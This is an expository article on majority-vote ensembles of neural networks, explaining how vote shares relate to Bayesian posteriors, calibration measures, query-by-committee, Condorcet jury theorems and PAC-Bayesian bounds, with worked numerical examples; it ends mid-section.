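# Majority-vote ensembles of neural networks and the uncertainty their votes measure

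## What are vote shares, posteriors and calibration?

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, and outputs a probability for each class on a fixed list. The probabilities add up to one, and the class with the highest probability is the network's answer. An ensemble is a group of such networks, called members, that all process the same input, together with a rule that combines their outputs into a single answer. The simplest rule is a vote. If eight out of ten members pick "cat", the vote share for "cat" is 80%, but the probability that the picture shows a cat can be close to 80% or far from it, depending on how the members were produced and how much their mistakes overlap.

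Hansen and Salamon (1990), in *Neural Network Ensembles*, used cross-validation (repeated testing on held-out parts of the data) to tune a single network, then showed that an ensemble of similar networks could reduce the remaining error. They also proved that if the members are wrong on an example less than half the time on average, and their errors are independent, the ensemble's expected error on that example falls to zero as the number of members grows. *Popular Ensemble Methods* (2011), a survey, restates this result and adds that the assumptions rarely hold in practice.

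For a long time, people built ensembles mainly to improve accuracy. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) used one to measure uncertainty in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. Their forecast was the average of the probabilities from several networks, five by default. The method has usually been called a "deep ensemble" since.

### Why networks differ after training on the same data

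An ensemble gains nothing unless its members differ, because identical networks cast identical votes. Training is random in two ways. The weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, start at random values. Training then changes them in many small steps, each based on a small batch of examples, and the order of the examples is also random. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found these two sources of randomness sufficient for good results, even though every member trains on the full dataset. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, tested each source separately in ensembles of language models and found that either one alone gives most of the benefit.

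Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, measured how much such small accidents matter by removing every other source of chance. They trained a network up to some point, copied it, and slightly perturbed one of the copies. Then they trained both copies on the same batches in the same order. Changing a single weight early in training was enough to send the copies to different end points, but the same change made later had no such effect.

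In one test of whether two trained networks were different, Kwok and colleagues moved in a straight line from one network's weights to the other's and measured the training loss, the quantity that training minimizes. If the loss rises along the way, the networks lie in separate low-loss regions. This is good evidence that training is unstable, but weaker evidence that the two networks would vote differently, because reordering a network's hidden units changes its weights without changing its outputs. They therefore also compared the networks after matching up their units, and compared their internal activations. A new random start does not change what all the members learn from the data they share, either.

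### One input and five networks

A majority vote, or hard vote, chooses the class picked by the largest number of ensemble members, regardless of how confident each member is. With more than two classes, the winner may have less than half the votes. The vote share of a class is the fraction of members that pick it. Probability averaging, or soft vote, takes the mean of the members' probabilities.

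Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and five networks give A the probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.55 and 0.3. Four of the five probabilities are above one half, so A's vote share is 0.8. The mean probability is 0.63. Kim and colleagues instead average the logarithms of the probabilities and rescale, which would give about 0.66. All three rules choose A, but with quite different confidence.

The gap arises because probabilities of 0.55 and 0.9 each count as one vote. If the fourth network's probability falls from 0.55 to 0.49, the vote share drops from 0.8 to 0.6, while the mean probability drops only from 0.63 to 0.618.

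The networks' outputs alone cannot show whether the vote share or the mean probability equals the chance that A is correct. In a simpler case, all five networks give A a probability of 0.6, so the vote share is 1 and the mean is 0.6. If the pictures are so blurred that the correct label is A only 60% of the time, and the networks have learned this exactly, the mean is correct and the vote share is far too high. The same outputs could also occur if A is always the correct label for pictures of this kind and the networks are underconfident, in which case the vote share is correct and the mean is too low.

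Interpreting a vote share requires information beyond the members' outputs. One approach is to argue, from how the members were produced, that counting their votes estimates a quantity with a known meaning, usually a Bayesian one. The other is to collect many predictions and compare them with the true outcomes.

### Prior, posterior and posterior predictive

Bayesian statistics treats the right model as unknown and spreads probability over the candidates. For a neural network, each setting $w$ of the weights is a candidate. The prior $p(w)$ is the probability given to each setting before any data come in. A common choice is a bell curve centred on zero, which favours small weights:

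$$p(w) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert w\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The posterior is the distribution over models after seeing the training data $D$. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability that the model gives to the data, and rescales so that the total is one:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}$$

The posterior predictive is the probability of a label $y$ for a new input $x$, averaged over all models, each weighted by its posterior probability:

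$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw$$

A bent coin illustrates all of this with two candidate models. Heads has probability 0.9 under the first model and 0.3 under the second, and the prior gives each model probability 0.5. Two tosses both land heads. This result has probability 0.81 under the first model and 0.09 under the second, so the posterior is 0.9 for the first and 0.1 for the second. The posterior predictive probability of heads on the next toss is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84.

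When the models vote, the first picks heads and the second picks tails, so a model drawn at random from the posterior picks heads with probability 0.9. This is the posterior vote probability, and it differs from 0.84 for the same reason that 0.8 differed from 0.63. If the five networks were random draws from a posterior, their vote share would estimate the posterior vote probability and their mean would estimate the posterior predictive, but ordinary training may not produce such draws.

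A posterior doesn't guarantee a good forecast either. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues point out that the result depends on the prior, and that a prior chosen for convenience can give unreasonable uncertainties. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) note in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that nobody can compute the integral exactly except for the simplest networks, so every practical method approximates it.

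### Noise in the labels and ignorance of the model

A probability such as 0.63 can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the outcome, and more training data does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right, which more data can reduce. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with heads and tails. Even the best model of a coin toss can give only probabilities. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but a dictionary would settle it. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty, makes a similar distinction: a person who knew the exact class probabilities for an input would have no epistemic uncertainty about it, even if those probabilities were spread over several classes.

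A single probability cannot separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, but the predictions of an ensemble's members can be used to estimate each. The standard method uses entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. For two classes, it is one bit for a fifty-fifty choice and zero for certainty. The method takes the entropy of the ensemble's mean prediction as the total uncertainty, the average entropy of the members as the aleatoric part, and the difference as the epistemic part. For the five networks, the mean of 0.63 has an entropy of 0.95 bits and the members average 0.81 bits, which leaves 0.14 bits for disagreement. Five networks that all gave 0.63 would have the same total and no epistemic part.

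It is debatable how seriously to take this split. Gillis and Trappenberg call it a modelling convention, because the same variation can count as aleatoric or epistemic depending on the class of models and the input features. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with two classes that may overlap when only one feature is measured, so that some examples look irreducibly ambiguous. Measuring a second feature can separate the classes and remove the supposedly irreducible uncertainty.

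*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that epistemic uncertainty cannot be both the disagreement term in the entropy split and the part that vanishes with more training data. In its noise-free example with two possible answers, the entropy split counts the whole bit of uncertainty as epistemic. More data of the kind the model meets in use removes none of that uncertainty, but a single observation obtained in another way removes all of it. Similarly, one dictionary entry would help with the Swahili word, while a million more pages of English text would not. Calling uncertainty "reducible" therefore requires specifying what data would reduce it. In the rest of this subject, that usually means more examples from the same source as the training set.

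### Calibration and the scores that measure it

The route that bypasses Bayes is to check forecasts against results. A classifier is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. The idea is older than modern machine learning: *V-ECE* (2026), a paper on estimating calibration error, traces it to the forecasting literature, to work by Murphy in 1973 and by DeGroot and Fienberg in 1983. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual definition for classifiers. If $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $\hat{P}$ the confidence in it and $Y$ the true class, perfect calibration means

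$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

If a model is calibrated, about 80 out of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. Calibration describes groups of predictions, because a single prediction is either right or wrong. For a patient who wants to know how far to trust her own test result, calibration gives only an average over people whose results had the same confidence.

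Expected calibration error (ECE) turns the definition into a number. It sorts predictions into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions. For 60 of them, the average confidence is 0.9 and 48 are right, so the accuracy is 0.8 and the gap is 0.10. For the other 40, the average confidence is 0.6 and 26 are right, so the accuracy is 0.65 and the gap is 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

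The ECE depends on how the predictions are grouped. With all 100 predictions in one group, the average confidence is 0.78 and the accuracy is 0.74, so the ECE is 0.04. The forecasts have not changed, but overconfidence in some of them now cancels underconfidence in others. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, lists further weaknesses. Groups with few predictions give noisy estimates, the standard version covers only the top class, and the measured ECE tends to fall as the test set grows, so results from test sets of different sizes are hard to compare.

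Small ensembles avoid part of this trouble. With five members and two classes, the winner's vote share can only be 0.6, 0.8 or 1, so inputs can be grouped by their exact share. To estimate how reliable a four-to-one vote is, one counts how often the majority was right on the inputs that produced such a vote. The result applies to that ensemble on that kind of data.

A perfectly calibrated classifier can still be useless. Lane gives the example of a dataset in which 60% of examples belong to one class. A classifier that gives that class a probability of 0.6 for every input has an ECE of zero, but it lacks resolution, meaning that its forecasts do not separate the inputs where the class is likely from those where it is not. On a dataset split evenly between two classes, a constant forecast of 0.5 is calibrated. A forecast of 0.8 for half the inputs and 0.2 for the rest is also calibrated if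 the class occurs at those rates in the two groups, but only this second forecast is useful for making decisions.

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) tells these two forecasts apart. It is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the true label:

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

A lower NLL is better. With natural logarithms, the constant forecast of 0.5 scores 0.69 and the forecast of 0.8 or 0.2 scores 0.50. NLL is a proper scoring rule, meaning that no forecast scores better on average than the true probabilities, so overstating or understating confidence worsens the expected score. Its drawback is that it combines calibration and resolution in one number, so a poor score does not show which of the two is poor.

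NLL can also help choose between the two numbers in the five-network example. If A is the true label, the NLL is 0.22 for the vote share of 0.8 and 0.46 for the mean of 0.63. If B is the true label, it is 1.61 for the vote share and 0.99 for the mean. The vote share therefore has the lower average NLL only if A is the true label on more than about 72% of such inputs. A unanimous vote gives any class without votes a probability of exactly zero, and if such a class is the true label even once, the NLL of the whole test set is infinite. Some test labels are mistakes, so this can happen even when the networks are right.

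## When does a vote share estimate a Bayesian posterior?

Suppose that someone can draw models at random from the posterior, so that probable models turn up often and improbable ones rarely. Let $h_w(x)$ be the class that model $w$ picks for input $x$. The posterior vote probability of class $c$ is the total posterior probability of all the models that pick $c$:

$$\pi_c(x)=\int \mathbf{1}[h_w(x)=c]\;p(w\mid D)\,dw$$

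The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Each draw picks $c$ with probability $\pi_c$. If the $M$ members of an ensemble are independent draws, the number of votes for $c$ behaves like the number of heads in $M$ tosses of a coin with bias $\pi_c$. The vote share therefore equals $\pi_c$ on average, and its standard error, the typical size of its deviation from $\pi_c$, is

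$$\sqrt{\frac{\pi_c(1-\pi_c)}{M}}$$

The vote share is a Monte Carlo estimate of the posterior vote probability because it approximates an integral by averaging over random draws. If that probability is 0.7, the standard error is 0.205 for 5 voters, 0.145 for 10 and 0.046 for 100. With two classes and ten voters, the class with probability 0.7 loses the vote about 5% of the time and ties about 10% of the time.

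Adding voters reduces this sampling error but doesn't change $\pi_c$, which depends only on the prior, the training data and the input. The result also requires the members to be drawn from the posterior. If they come from another distribution over models, as ordinarily trained networks may, their vote share converges to the vote probability under that distribution.

### Vote probability and label probability

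The posterior predictive is the same integral with the model's probability for $c$, $p(y=c\mid x,w)$, in place of the 0 or 1 that records its vote. The two integrals are equal if every model gives probability 1 to its chosen class, but they generally differ when the labels are noisy, because good models then give intermediate probabilities.

Argamon-Engelson and Dagan (1999), in *Committee-Based Sample Selection For Probabilistic Classifiers*, illustrate the difference with a coin that lands heads 55% of the time. With enough training, a classifier always predicts heads and is wrong on 45% of tosses, an error rate that further training cannot reduce. The table shows how the two probabilities change as the number of tosses grows, if 55% of them are heads and all biases are equally likely under the prior.

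| Tosses seen | Posterior vote probability of heads | Posterior predictive probability of heads |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.545 |
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.549 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.550 |

After 1,000 tosses, nearly every committee drawn from the posterior votes unanimously for heads. The vote share then accurately estimates the probability that heads is the more likely side, but it is a very poor estimate of the probability that the next toss lands heads.

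If there are two classes, each model is a fixed rule, and random errors flip a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all labels, then a posterior vote probability $\pi_c$ converts to a posterior predictive probability of $(1-\varepsilon)\pi_c+\varepsilon(1-\pi_c)$. With 10% of labels flipped, a unanimous vote corresponds to a label probability of 0.9, and a posterior vote probability of 0.7 corresponds to 0.66. The two probabilities then favour the same class, but with other kinds of noise they may not. For example, if three equally probable models give heads the probabilities 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, two of the three vote tails, but the posterior predictive probability of heads is 0.57.

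### Voting over every model that fits the data

*Estimating Average-Case Learning Curves Using Bayesian, Statistical Physics and VC Dimension Methods* (Haussler, Kearns and colleagues) studies a learner that knows a class of candidate rules, one of which produced all the labels without noise. The version space is the set of candidates that agree with every label so far. A rule that gets even one training label wrong has zero likelihood, so the posterior is the prior restricted to the version space and rescaled to total one.

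The Bayes algorithm predicts the next label by taking a vote over the whole version space, weighted by the posterior, and flips a coin in a tie. The Gibbs classifier instead draws one rule at random from the posterior and uses its prediction.

The vote is optimal if the true rule is a random draw from the prior. Given the labels, the true rule is then distributed like a draw from the posterior, so the next label is $c$ with probability exactly $\pi_c$. No method can do better than choosing the class with the larger $\pi_c$. The posterior vote probability is therefore also calibrated, meaning that over many learning problems drawn from the prior, a class with $\pi_c=0.7$ is correct 70% of the time.

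By the same reasoning, with two classes the vote is wrong with probability $\min(\pi_c,1-\pi_c)$. The Gibbs classifier is wrong when its rule disagrees with the true rule. The two rules are independent draws, so this happens with probability $2\pi_c(1-\pi_c)$. At $\pi_c=0.7$ the errors are 0.30 for the vote and 0.42 for the Gibbs classifier. Small committees fall in between, with an error of 0.39 for three draws and 0.34 for ten.

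One drawback of the vote, which Haussler and colleagues point out, is that the combined rule may lie outside the class of candidates. If every candidate separates two classes with a straight line, the majority vote can still produce a bent boundary.

Ruján's *Playing Billiard in Version Space* describes the geometry for the perceptron, a network with a single unit that outputs one of two classes according to the sign of a weighted sum of its inputs. Each perceptron is a point in the space of weights. Each training example rules out everything on one side of a flat boundary, so the version space is a polyhedron. A new input adds another flat boundary. If this boundary misses the polyhedron, all the perceptrons inside it give the same answer. If it cuts the polyhedron in two, the optimal answer is the one given by the perceptrons in the piece with the larger volume. These volumes are very hard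 to compute when there are many weights, so Ruján simulated a ball bouncing around inside the polyhedron and used its path to estimate the centre of mass, a single perceptron that approximates the vote.

### How much better the vote is than one random model

Opper and Haussler (1991), in *Calculation of the Learning Curve of Bayes Optimal Classification Algorithm*, calculated how fast a perceptron's error falls as it trains on more random, noisy examples. Their methods, from statistical mechanics, become exact as the numbers of examples and inputs both grow without limit. Under certain assumptions, the Bayes-optimal vote has a lower error than a standard Gibbs-type stochastic learner, by a factor that approaches the square root of 2 as the number of examples per input grows. They also showed that a network with a layer of hidden units can approximate the vote.

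Haussler and colleagues give error rates for a noise-free version. With $d$ inputs and $m$ examples, where $m$ is much larger than $d$ and both the inputs and the true weights are spread evenly over directions, the error is about $0.44\,d/m$ for the vote and $0.62\,d/m$ for the Gibbs classifier. With 100 inputs and 10,000 examples, the error rates are about 0.44% and 0.62%.

When errors are small, the vote's error is lower than the Gibbs classifier's by a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$, for a geometric reason. Buhot, Torres Moreno and Gordon (1997), in *Finite size scaling of the bayesian perceptron*, write a perceptron's error as the angle between its weight vector and the true one, divided by $\pi$. With all weight vectors scaled to length 1, let $R$ be the cosine of that angle for the Gibbs classifier. The true vector is distributed like another draw from the posterior, so any two draws also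 have cosine $R$ between them. The average of many draws then has length $\sqrt{R}$ and inner product $R$ with the true vector, so the cosine between the two is $R/\sqrt{R}=\sqrt{R}$. With many inputs, this averaged perceptron gives the same answers as the vote. For small angles, the cosine is about one minus half the squared angle, so taking its square root halves the squared angle and divides the error by $\sqrt{2}$.

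So a vote over infinitely many posterior draws makes about 29% fewer mistakes than one draw. This gain is far smaller than independent errors would bring, because all the draws depend on the same training examples. Buhot and colleagues also note that a committee of perceptrons is guaranteed to reach the optimum only with infinitely many members. They reached the same optimal performance with a single perceptron trained on a specially chosen cost function, so in this problem one perceptron can provide the benefit of voting at prediction time.

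With enough flipped labels, the set of models that fit all the training data (the version space) may be empty or contain only poor models. The posterior then gives some weight to models that make training errors. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels is flipped at random, each additional training error multiplies a model's weight by $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$, which is one ninth for $\varepsilon=0.1$. An ensemble whose members all fit a noisy training set perfectly is therefore not a sample from this posterior.

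### Query by committee

Disagreement between posterior draws is useful even before anyone knows the correct label. Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992), in *Query by Committee*, consider a learner that can choose which inputs to have labelled. In the noise-free setting, an input splits the version space into the models that answer yes and the models that answer no, and its label removes one of the two parts. The expected information in the label is the entropy of the split:

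$$-\pi_{\text{yes}}\log_2 \pi_{\text{yes}}-\pi_{\text{no}}\log_2 \pi_{\text{no}}$$

A label gives the most information, one bit, when its input cuts the version space exactly in half. The volumes of the two parts are usually impossible to compute, so Seung and colleagues draw a committee of $2k$ models from the version space and look for an input on which $k$ members vote each way. As the committee grows, the method approaches exact halving.

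A number-guessing game shows how the choice of queries affects learning. The learner has to find a hidden number between 0 and 1, and after each guess it learns whether the guess was too high or too low. The version space is the interval that remains possible. Guessing the middle halves the interval every time, so ten guesses shrink it by a factor of 1,024. Random guesses mostly land outside the interval and give no information, so the error falls only in inverse proportion to the number of guesses. Similarly, the perceptron's error falls exponentially with queries chosen by a committee but as an inverse power law with random examples, although a committee of two does little better than random choice while examples are few.

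The method has practical drawbacks. The perceptron training algorithm finds a point in the version space but not a random one, so Seung and colleagues followed it with a long random walk inside the version space before counting the votes. Queries also become harder to find as learning proceeds. Two posterior draws disagree exactly as often as one draw disagrees with the true rule, so once the Gibbs classifier's error reaches 1%, a committee of two disagrees on about one random input in a hundred. Cui, Saglietti and Zdeborová (2019), in *Large Deviations for the Perceptron Model and Consequences for Active Learning*, add that the exponential rate depends on a free choice of inputs. In chemistry, for example, most lists of numbers do not describe a real molecule, and a learner restricted to a fixed pool of candidates may have no input that splits the version space well.

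Argamon-Engelson and Dagan extended the idea to noisy labels by drawing the committee from an approximate posterior over probabilistic models. They measured disagreement by vote entropy, the entropy of the vote shares. With $M$ members, $K$ classes and $V_c$ votes for class $c$, it is

$$D(x)=-\frac{1}{\log\min(M,K)}\sum_c \frac{V_c}{M}\log\frac{V_c}{M}$$

The factor in front scales the result to run from 0 for a unanimous vote to 1 for the greatest possible disagreement. In one of their examples, four models each assign a probability of heads to coins of three colours. The last column of the table below adds the epistemic part of the entropy split.

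| Coin | Probability of heads in each model | Votes for heads | Vote entropy | Average entropy of the models (bits) | Epistemic part (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.55, 0.55, 0.60, 0.60 | 4 of 4 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.002 |
| Blue | 0.45, 0.45, 0.55, 0.55 | 2 of 4 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.007 |
| Green | 0.48, 0.75, 0.85, 0.95 | 3 of 4 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.12 |

Each model's prediction is nearly as uncertain for the red coin as for the blue one, but only the blue coin needs more tosses, because the models already predict the same side for the red one. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan use this example to argue for vote entropy over the uncertainty of single models.

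The last column ranks blue and green in the opposite order. Vote entropy is highest for blue, but the epistemic part is much larger for green. Each ranking suits a different purpose. If the four models are equally probable, finding out which one is right would raise the expected accuracy of calling heads or tails by five percentage points for blue and by only one for green. Someone who has to state the probability of heads would learn more from finding out which model is right for green, where the candidates range from 0.48 to 0.95.

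In tests on part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, verb and so on, committee selection greatly reduced the number of labelled examples needed for a given accuracy, and even a committee of two worked very well. An optional "temperature" multiplies the variance of the posterior so that members disagree more or less often. Changing it can help to pick examples, but at any temperature other than 1 the vote shares no longer estimate the posterior vote probability.

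### Votes as independent evidence

An older way to get a Bayesian probability from a vote, which goes back to the French mathematician Condorcet's 1785 study of juries, gives very different numbers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), Condorcet's theorem assumes that each voter is right with the same probability, above one half, and that the voters are right or wrong independently. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1.

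Suppose that eleven voters, each right 70% of the time, choose between two classes. Before anyone counts the votes, the majority has a 92% chance of being right. Now suppose that they split 7 to 4 for class A. If A is the true class, the probability of this particular set of votes is $0.7^7\times0.3^4$. If B is the true class, it is $0.3^7\times0.7^4$. Four votes on each side cancel, which leaves $0.7^3$ against $0.3^3$. With equal prior probabilities,

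$$P(A\mid 7\text{ to }4)=\frac{0.7^3}{0.7^3+0.3^3}=\frac{0.343}{0.370}=0.93$$

If the eleven voters were posterior draws, their vote share of 0.64 would estimate the posterior vote probability with a standard error of about 0.145.

*On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* (List, 2004) shows that, for voters of a given accuracy, Condorcet's formula depends only on the margin between the two sides, not on the number of voters or the vote share. A jury of 1,000 that splits 507 to 493 has a margin of 14, so its verdict is more reliable than a unanimous verdict from a jury of 12. If each voter is right 70% of the time, the odds in favour of the larger jury's verdict are more than 140,000 to 1. If 1,000 posterior draws split 507 to 493, however, the posterior vote probability is close to one half.

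List also shows that Condorcet's formula holds only for equal priors. If A has a prior probability of 0.1, a 7-to-4 vote raises it to only 0.59. The rule that only the margin matters fails if voters are better at recognizing one class than the other. It also fails if the voters' competence is unknown. In *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, Romeijn and Atkinson start from a uniform prior over the voters' competence, and their result depends on the size of the jury as well as the margin.

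The Monte Carlo calculation assumes that members are independent given the training data, while Condorcet's assumes that voters are independent given the correct answer, so that each vote adds evidence about it. If eleven doctors examine the same blurred X-ray, their votes show how doctors tend to read that image, and a thousand more doctors would only measure this tendency more precisely. Eleven tests with independent errors, however, could justify a probability of 0.93.

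Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, prove that if all the voters see the same body of evidence, the reliability of the majority approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading as the number of voters grows. That probability is usually below 1. If the evidence is misleading in one case in ten, even a very large jury is wrong in about one case in ten.

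Conditioning on the shared evidence can restore independence, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that it undermines the other assumption. Voters who are right 70% of the time overall are probably right less than half the time when the evidence misleads, and in those cases a larger jury is more likely to be wrong. For an ensemble trained on one dataset, the dataset is shared evidence of this kind. An average accuracy of 70% therefore isn't enough to turn a 7-to-4 vote into a probability of 0.93. The calculation also requires knowing how far the members' errors overlap.

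Majority voting can be the optimal decision under either reading. Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020) prove in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* that it minimizes errors when voters are independent and equally accurate and the classes are equally probable. A majority vote over a whole version space is also optimal if the true rule is drawn from the prior. The same answer can therefore be the best one in both settings but have a different probability of being right in each.

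### Posteriors that do not come from Bayes' rule

PAC-Bayesian theory, which proves upper limits on the error of randomized and voting classifiers, shares much of its vocabulary with Bayesian inference. In *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote*, Germain, Lacasse and colleagues (2015) start with a "prior" weighting of the voters, fixed before seeing the data, and a "posterior" weighting $Q$ that takes the data into account. $Q$ can be any weighting and need not come from multiplying the prior by the likelihood. They note that their priors have "only indirect links" with Bayesian ones. They call a classifier that draws one voter according to $Q$ the "Gibbs classifier", and mention that people sometimes call the vote weighted by $Q$ the "Bayes classifier", whether or not Bayes' rule produced the weights.

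PAC-Bayesian error bounds hold for any source of data, even if the true rule is not a draw from the prior. McAllester's *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection* gives a bound that depends on the training error of the randomized classifier and on how far the posterior $Q$ has moved from the prior. The bound is tightest when each voter's weight falls exponentially with its training error. The Bayesian posterior for randomly flipped labels has the same form, but the two agree only if the rate of decline matches the actual noise. Germain and colleagues' MinCq algorithm chooses $Q$ to minimize a bound on the vote's error, based on how accurate the voters are and how often they disagree. Because its weights are tuned to make the vote accurate, the weighted share need not be the probability of anything.

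The Gibbs classifier's error also gives a looser bound on the vote's error here. With two classes, the vote's error is at most twice the Gibbs classifier's, because whenever the weighted vote is wrong, voters with at least half the total weight are wrong, so the Gibbs classifier is wrong with probability at least one half. In the noise-free Bayesian setting, with the true rule drawn from the prior, the vote is never worse than the Gibbs classifier on average.

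Under an arbitrary $Q$, the Gibbs classifier and the vote can have very different errors. If voters with 51% of the weight are right on every input and the others are always wrong, the Gibbs classifier's error is 49% and the vote's is zero. If voters with 51% of the weight are wrong on the same fifth of the inputs and all other votes are right, the Gibbs classifier's error is about 10% and the vote's is 20%. An answer that wins with a share of 0.51 is therefore always correct in the first case and always wrong in the second.

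## Can the hidden units of one network act as voters?

A single network can contain a whole vote among perceptrons. Suppose that $K$ perceptrons receive the same input $x$, each outputs +1 or −1, and a final unit outputs the sign of their sum:

$$y(x)=\operatorname{sgn}\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K}\operatorname{sgn}(w_k\cdot x)\right)$$

This two-layer network is a committee machine, and its answer is the majority vote of its hidden units. Training changes only the hidden units' weights $w_k$, and every vote counts equally. Hidden units take far less computation than separate networks, but whether their vote share can replace that of an ensemble depends on how they get their weights.

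### Hidden units trained separately

Opper and Haussler approximate the Bayes-optimal vote with a two-layer network when the rule to be learned is a single perceptron. As Buhot and colleagues describe it, each hidden unit is a perceptron drawn at random from the version space. All the units learn from the same examples, but no unit's weights depend on the others' weights. The units are therefore independent draws from the posterior over perceptrons, and the share that outputs +1 estimates the posterior vote probability, as it would for separate networks.

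Even a few units reduce the error. In the noise-free setting, the true rule is distributed like one more draw, so the error of $K$ units is the probability that one draw disagrees with the majority of $K$ others. With 100 examples per input, this gives the following error rates.

| Hidden units | Error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62% |
| 3 | 0.53% |
| 5 | 0.50% |
| 11 | 0.47% |
| Unlimited | 0.44% |

Three units bring half of the possible gain.

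Opper and Winther, in *A mean field algorithm for Bayes learning in large feed-forward neural networks*, point out that averaging the drawn weights can replace the vote for a single perceptron but fails for networks with several layers. If the rule to be learned is a committee machine, the voters in the Bayesian vote have to be complete committee machines. Sollich, in *Learning from minimum entropy queries in a large committee machine*, samples such machines at random from those that fit all the examples, and estimates the probability of the label +1 by the fraction that output it. The hidden units inside each machine also vote, but only the vote share among the machines estimates a posterior probability.

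### Hidden units trained together

Ordinary training adjusts all the hidden units at once to make the network's output correct. In *Optimal learning in multilayer neural networks*, Winther, Lautrup and Zhang (1997) calculated how the units behave when a "teacher" committee machine with random weights supplies the labels and the learner is the same size. They compared the Bayesian vote over all machines that fit the examples, one such machine drawn at random, and the best possible single machine. Their results hold for machines with many hidden units and far more inputs.

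With few examples, the best single machine gives every hidden unit the same weights, so the units vote unanimously on every input and the machine does no better than a perceptron. As examples accumulate in this regime, its error levels off at about 21%, compared with 28% for the random machine. Treating the hidden units' vote share as confidence would give 100% confidence on every input, although about one answer in five is wrong.

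At 7.68 examples per weight, each hidden unit abruptly comes to resemble one particular unit of the teacher, and the error drops. The review *Neural networks* (2023) describes a similar transition in machines with only two hidden units. Winther and colleagues call this specialisation a division of labour. In this regime the Bayesian vote over whole machines beats the best single machine, although the gap closes as the number of examples grows.

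Specialized units produce the opposite problem. Suppose a machine with 101 hidden units has copied its teacher perfectly. The teacher's weight vectors are random and nearly at right angles to one another, so its units vote like 101 independent coin tosses. The winning side gets about 54% of the votes on average, but the machine is right every time, so the vote share is not the probability that the answer is right. A narrow vote carries some information if the copy is imperfect, because a few wrong units can then change the result.

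### The last layer as a weighted vote

Most networks also train the weights of the last layer. Germain and colleagues suggest reading each neuron there as a majority vote, because it adds up the outputs $g_i(x)$ of the previous layer, multiplied by weights $v_i$. If each $g_i$ lies between −1 and 1, a hidden unit votes for class A or class B according to the sign of $v_i g_i(x)$, with a strength that depends on its size. Let $z=\sum_i v_i g_i(x)$. The weighted vote share of class A is

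$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{z}{\sum_i |v_i|}\right)$$

The network's probability for A is usually $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which differs from the vote share. If $z=1$ and the absolute weights add up to 4, the vote share is 0.625 and the probability is 0.73. Doubling all the output weights leaves the vote share at 0.625 but raises the probability to 0.88. The probability therefore depends on both the vote share and the total absolute weight, which is learned in training.

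If eleven hidden units are right independently with probability 0.7, giving each the weight $\ln(0.7/0.3)=0.85$ reproduces Condorcet's jury calculation exactly. A 7-to-4 vote then gives $z=2.54$ and a probability of 0.93. If the units are instead copies of one another, the same weights turn a unanimous vote into a probability of 0.9999, when the right answer is 0.7. Weights of 0.077 would correct this. Training the last layer to minimize the negative log-likelihood pushes the weights towards such values, so it can allow for shared errors, which counting votes can't do. However, training can correct for those errors only if the hidden units get some training examples wrong. If the hidden units already separate all the training examples, larger weights keep lowering the training loss.

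Germain and colleagues qualify their reading because their theory assumes that the voters are fixed and only their weighting is learned, whereas a neural network learns the voters too. In 2015 they therefore described a PAC-Bayesian theory of neural networks as work still to be done. Bayesian methods that place a posterior only on the output weights also treat the hidden units as fixed.

### What PAC-Bayesian bounds certify

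Letarte, Germain and colleagues (2019), in *Dichotomize and Generalize*, took up that work for networks in which every unit outputs +1 or −1. They surround the trained weights $w$ with a bell curve of fixed width and consider the average output of all the networks that one could draw from it. For a single perceptron, the average has an exact formula. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the share of drawn perceptrons that answer +1 is

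$$\Phi\left(\frac{w\cdot x}{\lVert x\rVert}\right)$$

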